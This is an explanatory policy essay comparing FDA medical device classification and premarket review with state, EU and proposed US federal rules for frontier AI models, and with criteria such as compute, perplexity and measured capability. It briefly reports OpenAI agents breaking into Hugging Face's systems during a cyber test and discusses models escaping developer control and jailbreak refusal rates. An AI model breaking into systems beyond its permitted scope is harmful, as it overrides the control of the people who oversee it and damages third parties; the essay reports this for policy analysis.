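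A year later, a retrained version finds 188 bleeds and raises 72 false alarms, so the maker can release it without asking the FDA. Another version finds 192 bleeds but raises 110 false alarms. Some hospitals might prefer it, but the maker cannot release it under the plan because it fails the test. The plan also does not allow the maker to add skull fracture detection, because the FDA has never reviewed that task.

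In this example, every version has to meet the same fixed standard. If each version only had to come close to the one before it, small losses could build up, as they can along a chain of predicates. Congress removed another source of drift by letting later makers use only the version that the FDA cleared as a predicate, not one changed under its plan.

If the maker tests version after version on the same 1,000 scans and keeps whichever scores best, the program may end up suited to those scans and no better on others. The maker can reduce this risk by adding fresh cases. The method also depends on knowing in advance what will change and which test would reveal a problem. That is much easier for a program that finds bleeding than for one that holds conversations.

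### A device that can talk about anything

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency says on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The FDA took comments until 19 October.

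Rick Abramson, the head of the FDA's digital health centre, told the news site STAT that the agency's goal in seeking input was "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington thinks that could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

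One difficulty is that a device's class depends largely on its intended use. The maker of a scalpel can state its purpose and design the blade to suit, but a chatbot accepts open-ended questions, can perform several tasks and may give different answers to the same question. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that such features make a product's intended use harder to limit.

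Suppose a company offers a chatbot to explain blood test results. A patient asks what a high potassium level means, then whether her blood pressure tablets could be the cause, and then whether she should stop taking them. The first answer is general information and the last could endanger her, but the product and its label haven't changed. The FDA is therefore considering assessing risk over realistic conversations instead of single answers. It also suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive.

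### Grading risk by autonomy and consequence

The FDA's draft method places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does, from giving information to directing someone to act, then acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares submissions for makers of medical AI, gives some of the agency's examples.

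| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A function that only gives advice can carry a high risk. The FDA also suggests that functions for patients may rank as higher risk than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would count as harmful too, because needless emergency visits have costs.

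Covington points out that it isn't clear how the grid relates to the three classes. The legal test for a class also depends on how much the FDA knows about controlling a danger, which neither axis measures. Two functions could fall in the same square but need different classes if only one of them fails in ways that a special control can catch. According to the FDA's summary of a November 2024 advisory meeting, one speaker argued that some generative AI devices should be presumed to belong in Class III or face a stricter new route. A device with no predicate already starts in Class III by default.

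### Examining a device like a doctor

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question patients might ask. The FDA is considering a method "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Medical schools cannot test students on every case either, so they examine a sample of skills and then watch the students work.

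The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running the device through many test cases without patients. The paper proposes ten elements, and each maker would use those that suit its device. They include recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to steer it outside, expressing uncertainty, and calculating doses. Testers would also reword and repeat questions to see whether the answers stayed reliable, and check results across dialects and literacy levels. The maker of a device that can take actions would need to show, among other things, that the device stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

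The second stage would be clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigour:

1. running the device on records of real patients
2. running it in a clinic while hiding its output from the staff
3. having it deal with actors trained to play patients
4. asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases
5. conducting a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every device would need the last stage. The device's place on the grid would determine how much of each stage the FDA expected.

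Many medical questions have no single right answer, so graders need something to compare the device with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". This would measure the device against good care instead of an older product, removing the main weakness of the 510(k). But under present law, a maker filing a 510(k) would still need a predicate, and the paper does not resolve such legal questions.

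A medical exam works for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually handle easy ones, which may not be true of a language model. The model's training data may also have included a public test, in which case a high score shows little about its ability. The FDA lists this problem, known as contamination, among the drawbacks of public benchmarks. It also wants graders, including language models used as graders, to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model.

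### The model behind the device

Many of these products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may change. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors use it. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to the paper that Innolitics quotes. A developer can therefore sell the same model for medicine, coding and other uses without a device review of the model itself.

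This leaves the device maker responsible for something it may know little about. If the developer changes the model, a chatbot that passed its tests in March could behave differently in April, even though its maker changed nothing. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. A maker could insist on notice before a change, keep using the older version while it repeats its tests, and release the update only if the product still passes.

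The FDA also suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which would keep it confidential. The file might include the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the contents. The filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

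One file could serve dozens of device makers and spare reviewers from asking each of them questions that only the model's developer can answer. But developers have little reason to take part, since they would be disclosing trade secrets to help other companies' products through review. The FDA acknowledges this "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Developers might take part if hospitals and device makers began to prefer models with a file.

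### Monitoring in place of evidence before sale

The most contentious question in the paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring after sale. To monitor a device, makers might rerun their benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians check samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance.

Innolitics wants the FDA to make this trade and said it would file a comment. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before release, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring costs less at the start and can reveal failures that no one predicted. The firm's clients would gain from this change, but its point that a study covers only one version, group and time is sound for software that keeps changing.

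Kim opposes the general shift towards checks after sale. He argues that this approach depends on good surveillance and quick action, and that the FDA has a poor record on both. Data on harm from other cleared devices are thin, which supports his argument. At the 2024 meeting, a representative of the American Medical Association asked for thorough validation as well as surveillance after sale, according to the FDA's summary.

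Software does have the advantage that a maker can switch off a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a patient with a failing hip implant needs surgery. But this helps only if someone notices the fault, and ways of detecting faults in AI devices are only now being developed. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical products, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals. It will analyse 12 months of data, test selected devices itself and publish the results. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results are some way off, although the FDA accepted the first plans for changing AI devices after sale more than six years ago.

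If the agency accepts less evidence before sale, it would make sense to require a working monitoring system on the day of release, with a stated level of error at which the maker must withdraw the product. Otherwise the first patients would face the extra uncertainty without the protection meant to justify it.

### Reaching patients before authorisation

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a small pilot called TEMPO, which covers digital health devices for certain chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and anxiety. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while clinicians use its device in a new Medicare payment programme. Those requirements can include premarket authorisation and the rules for an investigational device exemption.

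The terms do not mention generative AI, but some of the products use AI to talk to patients. The FDA named its first participant, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Three more had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, Limbic, offers an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. MedTech Dive reported that the agent talks to patients by telephone and that a clinician oversees the service.

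The FDA expects to accept up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. A maker must be a US legal entity, and its device must not present a potential for serious risk. Before choosing a participant, the FDA may ask for data showing that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients. Participants must collect data on patient outcomes, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. They cannot offer the device for the same purpose outside the payment programme unless the FDA authorises it.

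Even so, patients may get less protection than they would in an ordinary study. The FDA says it might not enforce some requirements, including informed consent and review by an institutional board. The agency also states on its list of participants that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

The condition about serious risk is also hard to apply to a therapy service. A depressed patient may mention suicide in any call, and a poor response could be fatal even if the service's stated purpose is routine therapy. A supervising clinician reduces that danger only if he or she learns of the remark in time to act.

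Outside the pilot, sources disagree about whether the FDA has let any generative AI device onto the market. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on sale used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The sources may differ on what counts as a generative AI device. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions, so the maker could keep the device's medical role narrow enough to compare with an older product.

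## Which rules and proposals for frontier AI already resemble the three classes?

The FDA reviews medical products built on a language model but not the model itself. Rules for frontier models have come from states, the European Union and the White House, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. Like the device classes, these rules and proposals differ in what a company has to do before release. Under some, a developer only files and publishes documents, like the maker of a Class I device. Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks developers to show it a model early, which looks like a 510(k) notification. A few proposals would make developers wait for permission, as the maker of a Class III device must.

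### Duties to file and publish

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules, covers the main state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois will require an independent compliance audit every year from 2028.

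The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model reaches a set amount of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. Unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer does not have to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing the model. If the model later proves dangerous, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

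These duties closely match the FDA's general controls, but those controls cover nearly every medical device, whereas the AI laws put most of their duties on the largest developers or models. A company below the thresholds may have few duties or none. The AI laws therefore apply Class I duties mainly to the products that a device-style law would most likely put in Class III.

The FDA also decides what a quality system must contain, and its inspectors check that manufacturers comply. California lets each developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it. An auditor who checks only compliance with that framework can therefore pass a developer whose framework is poor.

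The federal government has so far relied on requests. Tam describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as part of a voluntary, industry-led approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though no statute requires it.

### Early access without a power to refuse

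In early May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared a planned review of AI models with the FDA's work. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes what followed. The White House chief of staff reportedly played down the comparison inside the administration. A leaked draft executive order would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed. On 21 May President Trump put off signing it at the last moment, after calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

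Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, in June. In it, he asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and only Congress could create such a requirement.

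The order resembles section 510(k) read on its own, which requires only 90 days' notice. A separate part of the device law gives that notice force by keeping a new device in Class III until the FDA finds it equivalent to an older one, so a maker that sells without an answer breaks the law. Under the order, a developer can release a model without an answer, or never submit it, without breaking any law. The order also gives reviewers no power to refuse a release if they find a serious danger.

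The published terms don't call for the reviewers to compare the model with a predicate, either. The closest equivalent is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which eases some duties for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

The order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to work out the details. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it would keep the resulting framework secret. Developers therefore cannot look up which models the review covers, when the 30 days start, what might extend them or how to appeal. De Mooy wants the government to publish these rules while keeping its tests classified, as it has long done with export controls on encryption. She would also let a developer release its model once the time runs out, unless officials invoke another legal power.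 Under the device law, a product under FDA review must stay off the market until the agency authorizes it, even if the review deadline passes.

The leaked draft gave the classified testing to the NSA. Görgen considers this choice of reviewer the biggest departure from the FDA, a civilian agency whose rules go through public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. An intelligence agency may want to use the hacking ability it finds in a model, a conflict of interest the FDA does not have when it reviews a pacemaker.

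The government has also restricted models by other means. De Mooy lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. About 100 organisations have early access to models under the review process, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy suspects that companies comply because resisting would hurt them more. Officials can therefore do more than the order's wording suggests. But unlike a company refused by the FDA, a developer they stop gets no published test or route to market.

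### Permission before release

The clearest counterpart to Class III is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would do much of the checking, whereas FDA staff review applications for premarket approval (PMA).

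Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, wants to license the companies as well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework she released on 1 October, which is not yet a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government test facilities and get federal approval before releasing them.

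That last requirement resembles premarket approval, since the government would judge each system on its own evidence. The rest of the framework follows the oversight of national banks. It would put union and public-interest representatives on company boards and stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The FDA has no such control over how a pacemaker company is owned or run. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

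House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

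The SAFE AI Act is closer to a strict version of Class II than to Class III. Its government standards for frontier models would work like special controls, so developers would know in advance what their models had to achieve. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until someone approved it, whereas the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let officials block a model and so depends more on whether they act in time.

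Two other parts of the SAFE AI Act have no close match in device law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They would therefore face both review and liability, whereas the maker of an approved device is protected from many lawsuits.

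Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues see as its biggest problem. The FDA's record with special controls suggests that writing the standards could take even longer. The secretary would almost immediately get one power, an emergency authority to stop a model. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said it was for cases of "serious and immediate danger".

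Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. It is closer to the FDA's rarely used power to ban a type of device than to premarket approval, which gives a company a way to win permission.

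### Powers to halt a dangerous model

A company seeking FDA premarket approval must produce evidence of safety before it can sell a device, whereas a developer subject to an emergency power can go ahead unless officials produce evidence of danger. News reports often blur this difference by describing any power to block a model as an FDA-style approval. The FDA has powers comparable to the emergency power, such as ordering a recall, over devices of every class.

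The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, combines an emergency power with duties like those in Class I. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, calls the bill "tiered, risk-based". The bill's duties build up as follows.

| Developer | Who counts | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model above a set amount of compute | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
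| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Register and pay a fee; publish and follow a safety framework; have compliance audited every year |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

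These tiers rank companies, whereas the FDA's classes rank products. A very large developer has the heaviest duties even if its latest model is harmless, and a smaller developer with a more dangerous model has lighter ones. But the outside body, unlike a compliance auditor, also judges whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to how the FDA weighs benefit against risk.

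A large developer would need a current registration to build or run a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did so without one. The registration resembles a licence in being mandatory, but the filing covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the official who receives it does not assess any model.

The secretary of commerce could use the emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain routes such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would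 last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Such an order could cover a model still in development, so the secretary could stop a release. Officials would need evidence of danger before the release, but the developer's report on a new model might arrive only that day. Outside assessors might warn officials earlier, but only about the very largest developers.

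The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the export control order against Anthropic was based on such a risk, the bill would prohibit another order like it. Developers would gain a published test and a chance to be heard in court.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, Trahan reworked the bill instead. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement,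 in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

The July text would have overridden state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined it as of 4 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

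Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft bill. It would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would get, so it was unclear whether officials would review every model or only those they suspected were dangerous.

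Anthropic's draft bill gives the government the narrowest power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could do so only with an order from a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, exceed the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for death and damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a PMA on its own authority.

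Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made a broader proposal. In an outline of 30 November, he proposed independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. This would restrict the company's internal use of the model, even before public release.

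None of these federal measures is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January. Democrats will control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Approval schemes from researchers

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an approval scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission to start a large training run. It would need a second approval to deploy the finished model, based on experiments showing that the model was safe. Monitoring would continue after release.

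The second gate is much like a PMA. The first has no real equivalent in device law, which lets a company build any prototype and requires an IDE only to try it on people. An earlier gate makes sense if a model can do harm before release, for example by escaping the company's control or being stolen. But the regulator would have to decide without a model to test, relying on the developer's plans and its record with earlier models.

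Salvador also lists difficulties. Developers might deploy models without permission, and regulators would need to define what makes a model ready and find experiments that reliably show it. They would also need a way to filter out safe models early, to avoid burdening harmless products with review. The FDA uses its lower classes for this.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked at how the FDA oversees the riskiest medical devices. It proposed approval gates for foundation models. Developers would have to prove safety, and the regulator could examine the evidence directly. Scrutiny would continue throughout a model's life. The institute would start these models near the top of the device scale, whereas Salvador would first separate out the largest projects.

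In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more cautious about copying the agency. It attributed much of the FDA's influence to its control over market entry, which makes companies produce information they would otherwise have little reason to gather. It also stressed that the FDA evaluates whether a product is effective as well as safe. The American bills concentrate on catastrophic risk, so they might do little about a model that is harmless but fails at the task its developer advertises.

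At least one person has suggested that the US government adopt device-like classes for AI. The suggestion came in a public comment for the *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms policy. The agency's own recommendations included independent evaluation and inspection of high-risk AI where needed.

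### The case against prior approval

Opponents of prior approval worry most about losing time to China. Trump gave that reason for postponing his order, even though the draft was voluntary. Sacks argued that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies. A hostile group could use a Chinese model against American hospitals even if no US regulator had allowed it on the market. The FDA does not face quite this problem, because a foreign pacemaker can harm Americans only if it is implanted in them.

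This is a good argument against long delays but a weaker one against early access. If a new model can find security flaws, a few weeks' notice gives defenders time to fix them before other models can find them too. Sacks also worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory, and the MONITOR Act, introduced six months after the order, gives that worry some support.

The administration has also resisted much lighter duties. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Some opponents of an "FDA for AI" therefore oppose any binding rule, including those that resemble Class I.

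A column in Semafor raises a more technical objection. People do not yet know exactly how large language models work, or whether anyone can fully control them, so few expect that a regulator could certify one as safe. The column compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe.

Under the device law, this kind of ignorance is a reason to put a dangerous product in Class III rather than let it through. But the objection does show how approval could go wrong, because an agency without reliable tests would have to refuse nearly every model or approve some on weak evidence. Its approval might then reassure people who should still be careful. The column also concedes that if a model could escape human control, society could not safely learn from accidents as aviation did.

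Approval also gives officials power they can abuse. De Mooy calls the unpublished list of organisations with early access an industrial policy without accountability. A licensing office that worked the same way could favour politically connected companies. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, and the bills in Congress offer more of both than the executive order does.

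The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Nearest class | Binding or voluntary | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks | Class I | Binding since January 2026 | None |
| New York's registration | Class I | Binding; main duties from January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's audits | Class I | Binding from 2028 | None |
| EU notification | Class I | Binding | None before release; can require withdrawal later |
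| Executive Order 14409 | Class II, but only the notice part of a 510(k) | Voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Class I, with a power to halt | Would bind; bill in committee | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, November reworking | Class I, with a power to halt | Would bind; not passed | Can block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Class I, with a power to halt | Would bind; private draft | Only through a federal judge |
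| Senate negotiators' draft | Unclear | Would bind; no text as of mid-September | Yes, but extent undecided |
| SAFE AI Act | Class II with special controls | Would bind; discussion draft | Yes, for unacceptable danger |
| MONITOR Act | Class III | Would bind; bill just introduced | Yes, approval needed before release |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Class III, plus a licence for the company | Would bind; not yet a bill | Yes, for high-risk systems |

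## What would put a frontier AI model in a higher class?

A medical device's class depends largely on its intended use. That criterion works badly for a frontier AI model, because its developer usually has no particular use in mind.

### Why intended use does not sort general-purpose models

If the stated use set a frontier model's class, a developer could stay in the lowest class by describing its model in general terms. It might say only that the model answers questions and carries out tasks. That description fits both a model that can write a sonnet and one that can break into a hospital's network, so both would be in the same class.

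A regulator could instead list dangerous uses and put duties on whoever uses a model in those ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, argue against relying on this approach for frontier models. They say that users are unlikely to notice if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, and that legislators cannot foresee all the uses of such a versatile model. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and services. It was worded so broadly that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media.

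A regulator can still use intended use to class finished products with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that explains blood tests. To class the underlying model, the regulator needs something it can examine regardless of what the developer says the model is for.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for standard designs is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training the same model on two trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold.

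The main advantage of classifying models by compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator could know a model's class before the model exists. An inspector could check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes compute as easy to measure and verify.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think it will get harder to measure the total compute used to train a model. They ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute from a training run that failed and had to restart. Developers could use such ambiguities to stay just below a regulatory threshold.

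Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons through a problem before it answers and does better with more computing power for that reasoning. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California bill of that year. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, released in 2023, among the models above the EU's threshold.

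Legal thresholds based on computing power have become outdated before. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Bullock and colleagues recount that ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly until the measure itself became useless. The EU's AI rules have some flexibility, since the European Commission can change the compute threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

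In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that developers instead compare models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 4. A better model might give it one in three, for a perplexity of 3. Perplexity reflects gains from more efficient training, which a count of operations leaves out. A staff member of METR, a group that tests AI models, called it "directionally much better than just compute" in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

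But perplexity also understates the abilities of models like o1. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that reasoning before answering greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. He also says that developers use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare. A regulator would need its own collection of text, kept out of every developer's training data.

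### Measured capability

A regulator could also class a model directly by what it can do. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI puts a model at High if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using flaws nobody knew about, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A model is at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

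- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer and, starting from an ordinary account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

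The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement to assign a level based on the results, and a company that wanted a lower class might have judged differently.

Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, the second of which concerns novel weapons. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first but not the second.

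An outsider can check such findings only with access to the right version of the trained model. OpenAI's published cyber results come from the version of Astra available to vetted defenders, not the default version. A reviewer who tested only the default version might see a much weaker model.

Capability tests also come late. Bullock and colleagues note that developers generally can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, but a model can do harm before it is finished or released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one.

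Even a perfect capability test would only partly determine a model's class under a device-style system, because device classes also depend on whether anyone knows how to control the danger. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring provide further protection, and OpenAI judged the whole set of safeguards good enough for release. A regulator that agreed could put Astra in Class II and make those safeguards its special controls, while one more worried about the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse could choose Class III.

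### Companies that class their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote its own thresholds, ran or arranged the tests, and decided what the results meant. Device manufacturers also make some initial judgements, but the FDA can overrule them and decides the class of each device type. No US law gives an official that power over Astra's level.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety advisory group may review the company's decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both are part of OpenAI. OpenAI can also change its own thresholds, whereas a pacemaker company can't change the legal test for Class III. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August, soon after Astra had come close to Critical.

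OpenAI seems to have been cautious with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until more than three weeks later. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release. This caution is to OpenAI's credit, but a scheme that relies on it would offer no protection from a less careful company.

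The EU's approach is closer to the FDA's, because the Commission can decide on its own initiative, or after a warning from its scientific panel, that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. Within that category, however, each developer defines its own risk tiers under the code of practice and decides how much risk it will accept. CSET points out that the developer has to set these limits in advance, which stops it from loosening them just before a release.

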